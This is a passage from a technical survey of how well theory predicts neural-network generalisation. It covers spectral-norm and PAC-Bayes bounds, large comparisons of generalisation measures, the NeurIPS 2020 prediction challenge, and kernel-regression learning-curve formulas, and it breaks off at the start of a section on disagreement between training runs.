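Two well-known bounds, one by Peter Bartlett and others and one by Behnam Neyshabur and others, use each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch an input. Both multiply the layers' norms together with a measure of how far the weights have moved from their starting values, then divide by the margin and by the square root of the number of training examples. All of these quantities can be measured in a trained network.

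In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether these bounds fall as the training set grows, as the error does. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, the test error fell roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds have the number of examples in the denominator, but their numerators grew faster because the weights moved further from their starting point and the spectral norms increased. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

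Nagarajan and Kolter thought the underlying problem was uniform convergence, a technique that nearly all such bounds share with the simple theorem about a list. It requires training error and true error to be close for every function in a family at once. Removing functions that training would never produce can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter built an example in which this does not help, even when the only functions left are those that training produces.

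Nagarajan and Kolter's example is a linear classifier with two classes. Each input has a signal part, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and a random noise part, which has far more dimensions than there are training examples. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the weights contain the signal direction plus the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The classifier gives each input a score, which is positive if the input is classified correctly. In their scaling, the signal adds 4 to every score. The noise adds about 32 more on a training example, because that example's noise vector is part of the weights, but almost nothing on a new example. New examples therefore score about 4, and the classifier gets nearly all of them right.

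Reversing every noise vector in the training set, while leaving the signals and labels unchanged, makes the memorised noise count against the right answer. The scores fall to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed set was as likely to be drawn as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlikely training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has a different bad set, so the bound cannot exclude them all. The bound on the generalisation gap must therefore be close to 100 percentage points, although the real gap is close to zero.

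Something similar happens in a real network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell points on a 1,000-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on one of radius 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified them all. The network's decision boundary lay between the spheres in most places but bulged around the training points.

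The theorem does not apply to training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, or to a hypothetical one-sided bound that ruled out only true error far above training error. The data in both examples are artificial, and it is a conjecture that ordinary networks also combine a simple overall boundary with complicated local detail. More importantly for forecasting, a vacuous bound can still contain a useful quantity. If networks with larger spectral norms reliably had larger generalisation gaps, one could fit a curve to that relationship and predict the gap from it, ignoring the value of the bound.

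### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds are the main attempt to use the properties of the particular trained network. Before seeing the data, the theorist chooses a probability distribution over weights, called the prior. After training, she chooses a second distribution, called the posterior, such as the trained weights with random noise added. The bound gives an upper limit on the average error of networks drawn from the posterior. Its complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

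If both distributions are bell-shaped with the same spread σ in every direction, the divergence is

‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²

where w stands for the trained weights and w₀ for the centre of the prior, often the starting weights or zero. Doubling the noise cuts the complexity to a quarter, but noisy weights may no longer fit the training data. In a flat region of the loss they can tolerate more noise, so the theorist can use a larger σ and get a lower bound. This gives flatness a precise role, and it also shows that flatness alone is not enough, because the distance from the prior matters as well.

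In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get error bounds below 100% for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their bounds apply to networks with random noise in the weights, and extending such results to the original network is difficult. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples.

In 2017 Laurent Dinh and others pointed out a further problem with flatness. Rescaling a network's weights can change how flat the loss looks without changing the function the network computes. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights going into a layer of such units by 10 and dividing all the weights coming out by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But a shift of the same size is now ten times larger relative to the outgoing weights, so the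 loss looks sharper. Researchers can reduce this problem by making the shifts proportional to the size of each weight.

### Ranking thousands of networks

By 2019 researchers had proposed many measures but had made few fair comparisons between them. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time. They varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, the optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each setting had three options, giving 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. They trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it once on photographs of house numbers. They stopped training when the loss reached a fixed low value, because otherwise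 the training loss alone would have predicted much of how well the networks generalised.

They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, τ. To compute it, take every pair of networks and check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then subtract the number of pairs that disagree from the number that agree, and divide by the total number of pairs. Suppose four networks have these values:

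| Network | Generalisation gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 points | 20 |
| B | 8 points | 35 |
| C | 11 points | 30 |
| D | 14 points | 50 |

In five of the six pairs, the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The exception is B and C, where B has the higher measure but the smaller gap, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a perfectly reversed ranking scores −1, and a ranking unrelated to the gaps scores about 0.

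A measure can get a high τ just by reflecting a network's depth. Suppose that A and B are deep networks and C and D are shallow. A measure that is 0 for deep networks and 1 for shallow ones gets four pairs right and ties on the other two, so it also scores 4/6 = 0.67. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have scored 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. They call this average Ψ, and the depth measure's Ψ is only 0.11.

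Even Ψ does not rule out a common cause. Raising the learning rate may lead to flatter solutions and, separately, to smaller generalisation gaps. Flatness would then correlate with good generalisation even if making a network flatter by other means did not improve it. This may not matter for forecasting as long as the networks vary in the same ways as before, but it does matter when someone changes a setting that did not vary in the sample.

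The table gives scores from their main CIFAR-10 results. The path norm multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products over all paths. Gradient noise is how much the gradient varies from one batch to the next. The last two rows are for an imaginary forecaster who estimates each network's true gap with random errors of a typical size.

| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ, one setting changed at a time |
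|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap, with errors of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
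| True gap, with errors of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

The spectral-norm bound did worst. It was wrong more often than right for each of the seven settings, partly because stronger dropout usually reduced the gap while making the weights larger. Reversing its predictions would give a respectable forecast, but would mean abandoning the theory's assumption that a higher bound goes with a larger gap.

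Sharpness did best, but theory deserves only part of the credit. The winning version measures how large the most damaging change to the weights can be, in proportion to their size, before the training error exceeds 10%. PAC-Bayes theory gives a reason to measure this, and Jiang and colleagues derived bounds that contain it. But the measure is only one part of the bound, and it is very close to one that Nitish Keskar and others had proposed in 2016 on the basis of experiments. The bound based on the worst possible change also ranked the networks better than the one based on random changes, even though it is always looser.

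As a baseline for judging the 0.516, Jiang and colleagues' scores for seven rules of thumb are useful. The rules include that smaller batches, higher learning rates and deeper networks give smaller gaps, and each applies to one setting. Their scores average 0.59, higher than Ψ for any measure in the table, and using them requires no measurement of the trained network. However, the rules can't be used to weigh a change in depth against a change in learning rate, while sharpness can be used for this to some extent.

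Sharpness, the best of these measures, ranked all the networks together slightly better than the imaginary forecaster with errors of 5 points. If a network gets about 20% of new images wrong, a held-out test with only 64 labelled images also has a typical error of 5 points. So sharpness ranked the networks as well as a held-out test with perhaps a hundred labelled images would.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite and others, 2020), a second large comparison, examined how robust such results are. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) cite both this study and Jiang and colleagues' as evidence that no single measure explains generalisation under every change to training.

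### The 2020 competition

Competitors in the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning challenge, at NeurIPS 2020, had to rank networks by generalisation gap on tasks they had not seen. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) describes the set-up. The challenge used 550 networks in eight groups, trained on six image datasets, all with a training accuracy of about 99% or more. Competitors could develop their measures on four of the groups, and the organisers judged the measures on the other four. The score, from 0 to 100, is based on how much a measure helps to predict which of two networks has the larger gap when any two of their training settings are already known. This controls for common causes more strictly than Ψ does.

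The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, multiplied a measure of how well the network's activations separate the classes into clusters by the network's accuracy on artificial images made by blending two training images of the same class. Their measure scored 22.92 on the unseen groups. The runners-up measured how well a network performed on altered versions of its training images, such as flipped or cropped ones. They scored about 39 on the groups they could study but about 10 on the unseen groups. A margin measure that Natekar and Sharma also entered fell from 31.56 to 13.93.

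None of the leading entries was a generalisation bound. The winning measure draws partly on the idea that a good network should separate classes cleanly and behave smoothly between examples, but no theorem connects it to the generalisation gap. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (Mežnar and Škrlj, 2020), which placed eighth, used an automatic search to choose its measure. A program tried all 2,187 ways of adding, subtracting or ignoring seven simple quantities, including the share of weights that had changed a lot in training.

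Later researchers got higher scores on the same networks, though Mouton warns that they may have tuned their methods on groups that were meant to stay unseen. The most successful method on the groups it covered trained an image generator on the training data and tested each network on the generated images. It averaged 50.93 on the four development groups, but two of the other groups had too few images to train the generator properly. The method is a held-out test that uses generated images, and Mouton says it is hardly a complexity measure. It assumes that the generated images resemble real new ones.

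Mouton's own proposal is a better example of a measure chosen for a reason. The distance from a training image to the nearest point where the network changes its answer had predicted generalisation poorly. Mouton suspected that this point often lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. When he searched only along the directions in which the training images vary most, the distances predicted generalisation better than other margin measures did. His idea came from modest reasoning about data rather than from a general theory of learning.

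### Small changes that break a measure

Zhang and Louis made small changes to training that hardly affected a network's test error, and checked whether the complexity measures also stayed nearly the same. Most of their examples use ResNet-50, a common image network, and FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

The path norm, which had done fairly well in 2019, failed badly. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, it started at around 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as the researchers added data. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was much the same throughout. Cutting the learning rate also reversed how the path norm responded to wrong labels in the training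 data.

Measures could also change after the network had classified every training image correctly. With Adam, the path norm kept rising, while with the other optimiser it slowly fell. A prediction based on the path norm would therefore depend on when training stopped.

A standard PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to the optimiser, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The tightest recent bounds, by Sanae Lotfi and others, first compress the network. Zhang and Louis found that the compressed network's training error was large and close to its test error, while the complexity term barely changed with the amount of data, on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Those bounds came close to the true error mainly because they include this training error.

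Zhang and Louis prove the most general result, which applies to the many modern networks that contain normalisation layers. These layers cancel out the overall scale of the weights before them. The proof shows that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights become enormous in one of them. A measure that depends on the size of the weights therefore gives two different predictions for the same function, at least one of which must be wrong.

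One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since different optimisers can find solutions that generalise differently. Zhang and Louis accept this, and object only to measures that change a lot when the error and the predictions do not. A second objection is that better versions of the measures already correct for scale. They reply that several of the measures they tested were corrected versions. Their examples do not rule out a measure working among networks trained with the same recipe, but a curve fitted to past results can also work in that case.

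The measure that did best in their tests estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels. The estimate comes from a kernel calculation and does not use the trained network. On two-class versions of the three datasets, the measure ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and followed the fall in error as the data increased. Because it does not depend on how the network was trained, it cannot help anyone choose between two networks trained on the same data with different optimisers.

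### Bounds for the individual network in 2026

Theorists have continued to look for bounds that depend on what a particular network has learned. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove one for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. The bound depends on a quantity they call the Riemannian dimension. Roughly, this is the number of directions in which a layer's activations really vary, multiplied by the size of the layer and summed over all layers. If the activations of a very wide layer vary in only a few directions, the layer adds little to the total, so a larger network can have lower complexity.

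They computed it for fully connected networks of seven widths on MNIST, and for six ResNets on CIFAR-10. The ResNets gave the more encouraging results, although the theorem does not strictly cover them:

| Network | Generalisation gap | Riemannian dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7.52 points | 8.80 million |
| ResNet-32 | 6.95 points | 9.99 million |
| ResNet-44 | 6.27 points | 6.34 million |
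| ResNet-56 | 6.37 points | 5.20 million |
| ResNet-74 | 6.15 points | 3.24 million |
| ResNet-110 | 5.76 points | 2.58 million |

The measure puts 13 of the 15 pairs in the right order, for a τ of 0.73. It improves on VC dimension, which rises about fortyfold from the first network to the last while the gap shrinks. But the number in each network's name is its depth, and ranking deeper networks as better gets 14 pairs right. On MNIST, the measure fell steadily as the networks grew wider, while the gap varied between 1.6 and 2.15 points with no clear trend, so τ is only 0.05. The gaps are so similar that some of this variation is probably sampling noise.

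The ceiling itself still appears vacuous. Ignoring constants, it is the square root of the ratio of the dimension to the number of training examples, which is about 7 for ResNet-110. The unconditional version of the bound also depends partly on the unknown population, and Li and Xu leave open the question of when it can be calculated from the training data alone. They did not run tests like Zhang and Louis's, with different optimisers and equal error, which would be the natural next step.

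*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) separates the parts of the training outputs that can affect predictions on new data from those that cannot, using a kernel that changes as the network learns. The paper tests this theory mostly by turning it into a training rule. The rule updates a parameter only if its gradients are consistent enough across the examples in a batch, meaning that the square of their mean exceeds their variance divided by one less than the batch size.

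They tested the rule on three problems. A small network that solves a physics equation from noisy starting data reached a target error in 2.4 times fewer steps than with the best-tuned standard optimiser. A two-layer transformer learning division in modular arithmetic reached 95% accuracy on unseen cases after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. For the third problem, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on human preferences after reversing 30% of them. Its accuracy at identifying the preferred answer rose from 56.6% to 64.1%.

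In these experiments the theory helped networks generalise better or sooner, which is arguably more useful than ranking them after training. But the rule could work for simpler reasons than the full theory gives, since ignoring gradients that are mostly noise would be sensible without it. A developer would still have had to test the resulting language model on clean held-out data, as Litman and Guo did, to find out how well it had learned the preferences.

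## Learning curves predicted from the statistics of the data

Most complexity measures can only rank networks that are already trained. For a simpler method called kernel regression, theorists can calculate the test error itself (the error on new data), sometimes before any training. Repeating the calculation for training sets of different sizes gives a learning curve, which shows how test error changes with the number of examples. Kernel regression matters here because very wide neural networks behave like it under certain conditions.

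### Kernel regression and its modes

A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input x from its similarity to each of the n training inputs:

f̂(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

The coefficients have an exact solution, a = (K + δI)⁻¹y, where K is the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, y is the list of training labels and I is the identity matrix. The ridge parameter δ controls how closely f̂ fits the labels, and when δ = 0, f̂ fits them exactly. The solution doesn't depend on a random starting point, so the same data always give the same predictor.

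To analyse the method, theorists split functions into modes, also called eigenfunctions. The modes φ₁, φ₂, … depend on the kernel and the distribution of inputs. They are uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. Averaging K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives λᵢφᵢ(x), the same mode multiplied by its eigenvalue λᵢ. Smooth modes have large eigenvalues because they survive this averaging over similar inputs, while rapidly varying modes mostly cancel out. In the curve-fitting example from Lavie and colleagues, the modes are the Legendre polynomials, and the low-degree ones have the largest eigenvalues.

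The target function, which generates the labels, is a weighted sum of modes with coefficients vᵢ. If its total variance is 1, vᵢ² is the share of that variance in mode i.

### Why very wide networks behave like this

Suppose that training moves a network's parameters only slightly from their starting values θ₀. Its output is then approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss. This expression can be a complicated function of x, but it is linear in θ. Training therefore amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of features, one for each parameter, that measure how much the output would change if that parameter moved. The matching kernel is the neural tangent kernel:

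K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same change to the parameters would move both outputs in the same direction.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and others showed that, under a standard scaling of the weights, the approximation becomes exact as the layers become infinitely wide. A very wide network has so many weights that each needs to change only slightly for the output to fit the data. The randomness of the starting weights also averages out, which leaves a single kernel for each architecture. Gradient descent on the squared error, run until the training error is zero, then finds the same function as kernel regression with δ = 0.

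### From eigenvalues to test error

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the expected test error. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent formula by a simpler route. In their notation, the first step is to find the positive number κ for which

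Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n

The next is to compute the learnability of each mode, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). This is the fraction of the mode that the regression recovers on average, and it is close to 1 for eigenvalues far above κ and close to 0 for eigenvalues far below it. The expected squared error on new inputs is then

test error = n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²) × Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

The second sum adds up the parts of the target that the regression misses. The factor in front accounts for the randomness of drawing a particular training set. Noise in the labels would add its variance to the second sum.

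When δ = 0, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to exactly n, which Simon, Dickens and colleagues call a conservation law. Each training example adds one unit of learnability, which is divided among the modes, so a kernel that does better on some targets must do worse on others.

As an example, take a kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.001, and train on 20 examples with no noise and no ridge. The first equation becomes

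10/(1 + κ) + 1/(0.001 + κ) = 20

which gives κ ≈ 0.091. The learnability is 0.916 for each large mode and 0.011 for each small one. Of the 20 units available, the ten large modes take about 9.2, and the thousand small ones share the other 10.8. The squares of the learnabilities add up to about 8.5, so the factor in front is 20/11.5, or 1.74.

If the target lies entirely in the large modes, the expected test error is 1.74 × 0.0836² ≈ 0.012, or about 1% of the target's variance. If it lies entirely in the small modes, the error is 1.74 × 0.989² ≈ 1.70. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so in the second case training on the 20 examples makes predictions worse. The regression fits the labels partly with large modes that are unrelated to the target, which adds error on new inputs.

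The same calculation for other sample sizes gives two very different learning curves:

| Training examples | κ | Learnability, large modes | Learnability, small modes | Test error, target in large modes | Test error, target in small modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.0007 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.98 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | 1.19 |
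| 100 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.000002 | 0.52 |

For the target in the small modes, the error peaks at about 11 examples, just above the number of large modes. The regression needs more than 100 examples to do better than always predicting zero. Real targets usually have some variance in both groups, so their errors are weighted averages of the last two columns. With 90% of the variance in the large modes and 20 examples, the error is about 0.18, nearly all of it from the 10% in the small modes.

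The kernel, inputs and sample size are the same for both targets, so measuring only these cannot distinguish the two learning curves. Predicting the curves also requires knowing how each target divides among the modes, which Canatar and colleagues call task-model alignment.

### Tests of the formula

Canatar and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a two-layer network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the 0-or-1 target had more of its variance in the kernel's leading modes. Test error fell faster on the 0-or-1 task as the training set grew, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured error on both tasks. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks, with four hidden layers of 500 units, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the formula again predicted the test errors well.

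The formula also gives results that would be impractical to obtain by experiment. In the parity problem, for example, the learner must predict whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Simon, Dickens and colleagues showed that kernels in a broad class, which includes the tangent kernels of fully connected networks, need at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε) examples to reach an error of ε. For 21 bits and an error of 0.25, that is 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

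The derivation's weak point is that it treats the modes as independent Gaussian variables. They cannot be independent, since all are functions of the same input. The good fit to real images is evidence that this error makes little difference there. Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023) proved a Gaussian equivalence of this kind for one family of models in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Errors*.

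A more practical objection is that Canatar and colleagues used a large labelled dataset to compute the modes and the target's share in each. Someone with that many labels could measure the learning curve directly by training on subsets of different sizes. The tests are good evidence that the theory is right about kernel regression, but they do not show that using it takes less work than measuring the curve.

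### Estimating test error from training error

A second result needs no knowledge of the target beyond the training labels. When the ridge δ is above zero, the theory gives a fixed ratio between the two errors:

test error = (nκ/δ)² × training error

In the example with 20 training examples, a ridge of 1 raises κ to about 0.174, so the expected test error is about 12.1 times the expected training error. For the target with 90% of its variance in the large modes, the expected training error is 0.0155 and the expected test error is 0.187. For a target entirely in the small modes, both errors would be about eight times as large, with the same ratio.

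The researcher can estimate κ from the training inputs as well. If s₁ to sₙ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, the estimate of test error becomes

training error ÷ (average of δ/(δ + sᵢ))²

The average measures how much of an arbitrary pattern in the labels the regression would leave unfitted, which is about 29% in the example. A method that can fit the other 71%, even when the pattern is meaningless, will have a training error well below its test error, and the formula corrects for this.

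Peter Craven and Grace Wahba proposed this estimate, generalised cross-validation, in 1978. It modifies leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the prediction for each example after training on all the others. The recent theory explains why this older formula should still work when a model has far more parameters than examples. In *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan found a similar link between training and test error in a wide range of related models.

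In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested the estimate on features from real networks. They computed the tangent kernels of ordinary-width ResNets, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and used these kernels for regression on five image datasets. They compared the estimate with the actual test error as they varied the ridge penalty and the number of training examples. More than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true value, in both absolute and relative terms.

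The table gives the correlation between each estimate and the actual squared error. The norm-based estimate uses the size of the fitted coefficients, and the spectrum-based one uses the eigenvalues without the labels. The last two columns give the share of test images misclassified by the kernel method and by the same network after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Images and network | Cross-validation formula | Spectrum-based | Norm-based | Misclassified, kernel | Misclassified, fine-tuned |
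|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (untrained) | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The norm-based estimate was misleading, because the coefficients grew as more data reduced the error. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same fault in bounds for neural networks. The spectrum-based estimate was inaccurate on some datasets, even though Wei and colleagues chose its two constants to fit the test errors as well as possible.

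But norms are a weak baseline. For kernel regression, one can compute the leave-one-out errors exactly without refitting the model, by dividing each training error by a number specific to that example. The generalised formula replaces those numbers with their average. Wei and colleagues note that cross-validation can fail in high dimensions, but comparing the formula with it would have been a harder test of what the theory adds.

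The theory was more useful in explaining why training on ImageNet helped. Wei and colleagues found that the trained networks did better because more of the target lay in their leading modes. The trained networks' eigenvalues fell more slowly than those of untrained networks, which on its own should have made learning harder. If training had compressed images into fewer important directions, the eigenvalues would have fallen more quickly. By estimating both effects from training data, the researchers could also predict how fast the error would fall with more examples. For CIFAR-10, they predicted that it would fall as n^−0.181 with the trained network and n^−0.066 with an untrained one. The measured exponents were −0.162 and −0.059.

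### Predicting the curve from raw data

All of this requires computing a kernel on many pairs of inputs. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid this computation for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. These include the Gaussian kernel and the tangent kernels of fully connected networks.

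The prediction starts from the covariance of the data, which records how pixel values vary together and gives a set of principal directions with a variance along each. The modes are approximately Hermite polynomials of the position along these directions, a family that starts with 1, x and x² − 1 and whose members are uncorrelated on Gaussian data. The eigenvalue of each mode is approximately the product of the variances of the directions in it, multiplied by a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. If the first two variances are 0.3 and 0.1, the product of the first two coordinates has an eigenvalue of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 times the constant for degree two. The square of the second coordinate has an eigenvalue of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times the same constant, so the regression needs more examples to learn it.

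With these approximate modes, Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves on ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m (several million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10). For artificial targets, they accurately predicted how many examples the regression needed to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factors that theories of learning often leave out. They could also predict the curves for the real image labels after using labelled images to estimate how much of the target lay in each polynomial.

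Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation only for Gaussian data, in limiting cases, and otherwise present it as a claim that may fail on any given dataset. It worked best on CIFAR, which has the most complicated images, then got worse on SVHN, MNIST and tables of ordinary numerical data, in that order, because the simpler datasets look less Gaussian. It also failed when the kernel was too narrow. These results give fairly clear conditions for when to trust the approximation, which a curve fitted to past results would not provide. Numerical tests in *Learning between the peaks* (2026) further support the approximation. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) proves a related result, that if the variances of Gaussian data fall quickly enough as a power law, the eigenvalues of certain kernels fall at the same rate.

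The method saves work, but it still needs labels for real tasks. It is probably most useful for comparing kernels or dataset sizes before running anything, since one estimate of the target works for every kernel in the class.

### Networks that learn their features

The theory's main limit is that a kernel's features stay fixed, whereas those of practical networks usually change during training. Lavie and colleagues point out that the effective kernel of such a network moves towards the target, which can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning misclassified fewer images than the kernel on all four datasets where they compared the two, so an accurate estimate of the kernel's error does not give the fine-tuned network's error.

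Finite width causes a separate problem. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) calculates how the errors of models with a random, frozen first layer differ from those of the average kernel. It proves that no formula based only on training-set quantities can always recover this correction to the test error, because two models can have identical features on every training input but different ones on an unseen input. Generalised cross-validation succeeds because it assumes that new inputs are statistically like the old ones.

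Some predictions from fixed kernels also hold for networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on one polynomial target at a time, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m. The training time needed to reach an error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue calculated for that polynomial. So the kernel theory predicted which targets would take the networks longer to learn, but not their test error on a limited dataset.

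In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) applied the kernel recipe to a problem usually associated with transformers. The model sees several pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule, and must predict y for one more x. Its training data come from a limited set of rules. It can memorise these and assume that one of them always applies, or it can infer the rule from the pairs, which also works for rules it has never seen.

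The calculation shows that kernel regression first learns simple parts of the memorising solution, and that these alone come close to the general method. As training data increase, the error on new rules therefore falls at first, then rises as the regression learns the more complicated parts. In experiments with 16 training rules and up to 50,000 training sequences, the measured errors followed the calculated curves. According to the theory, memorisation depends on statistics of the set of rules beyond their average and spread. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing those statistics while keeping the number of rules the same, and the transformers began to memorise much later. This is good evidence for the theory, which correctly predicted how changing the data would affect a kind of model it was not derived for.

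Other researchers have built feature learning into the theory from the start. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces a two-layer network with a few equations that track how strongly the network responds to each relevant direction in the input. For the simplest target, the equations track only two numbers, a and b, and the loss is ½(1 − cab)² for some constant c. The method roughly reproduces the loss curves of real two-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data. It also predicts that, other things being equal, a network needs √2 times as many steps to learn the product of two input directions as to learn the square of one, and experiments confirmed this. But the equations do not follow rigorously from those of the network, and they become less accurate when individual units specialise in different parts of the task, as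 units in practical networks often do.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) gives exact learning curves for labels produced by another network. Features become learnable one after another as the data increase, and once all of them are learnable, the error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. However, these curves describe the best possible learner, which gradient descent may not match. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) aims only to predict how the number of examples needed grows with the size of the problem, not the exact number. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any theory could accurately account for every detail of architecture, data and training. Mean-field theory also allows for learned features, but so far it has mainly helped researchers choose training settings. None of this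 work can yet predict the test error of a practical feature-learning network from the statistics of a real dataset, as Karkada and colleagues can for kernels.

A theory can accurately predict a network's average error without predicting which inputs the network will get wrong. PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to neural networks, is developing a theory of "error geometry" to predict which related test examples a model will learn or miss together. If a test example closely resembles part of the training set, its error should depend on that resemblance, and the model may fail on all the examples that resemble the same part. This would matter most for large models trained on text from the web, because many test questions partly resemble their training data. PIRAMID has announced a result for models with random, frozen features but has not yet published it. The group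 lists an extension to learned features among its next targets, which will be harder because training then changes which examples the network treats as similar.

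## Estimating test error from disagreement between training runs

For networks that learn their features, theory cannot yet calculate test error, but a simple experiment can often estimate it. The researcher trains the network twice with different random seeds, runs both copies on the same unlabelled inputs, and counts how often their answers differ. This disagreement rate is often close to the error rate of either copy. Researchers noticed the match before a theorem explained it, which makes it easier to see what the theorem added.

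### How close the match is

Suppose two copies each get 20% of new inputs wrong. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 40% of inputs if they never get the same input wrong. Any rate in between is possible, but they usually disagree on around 20%.

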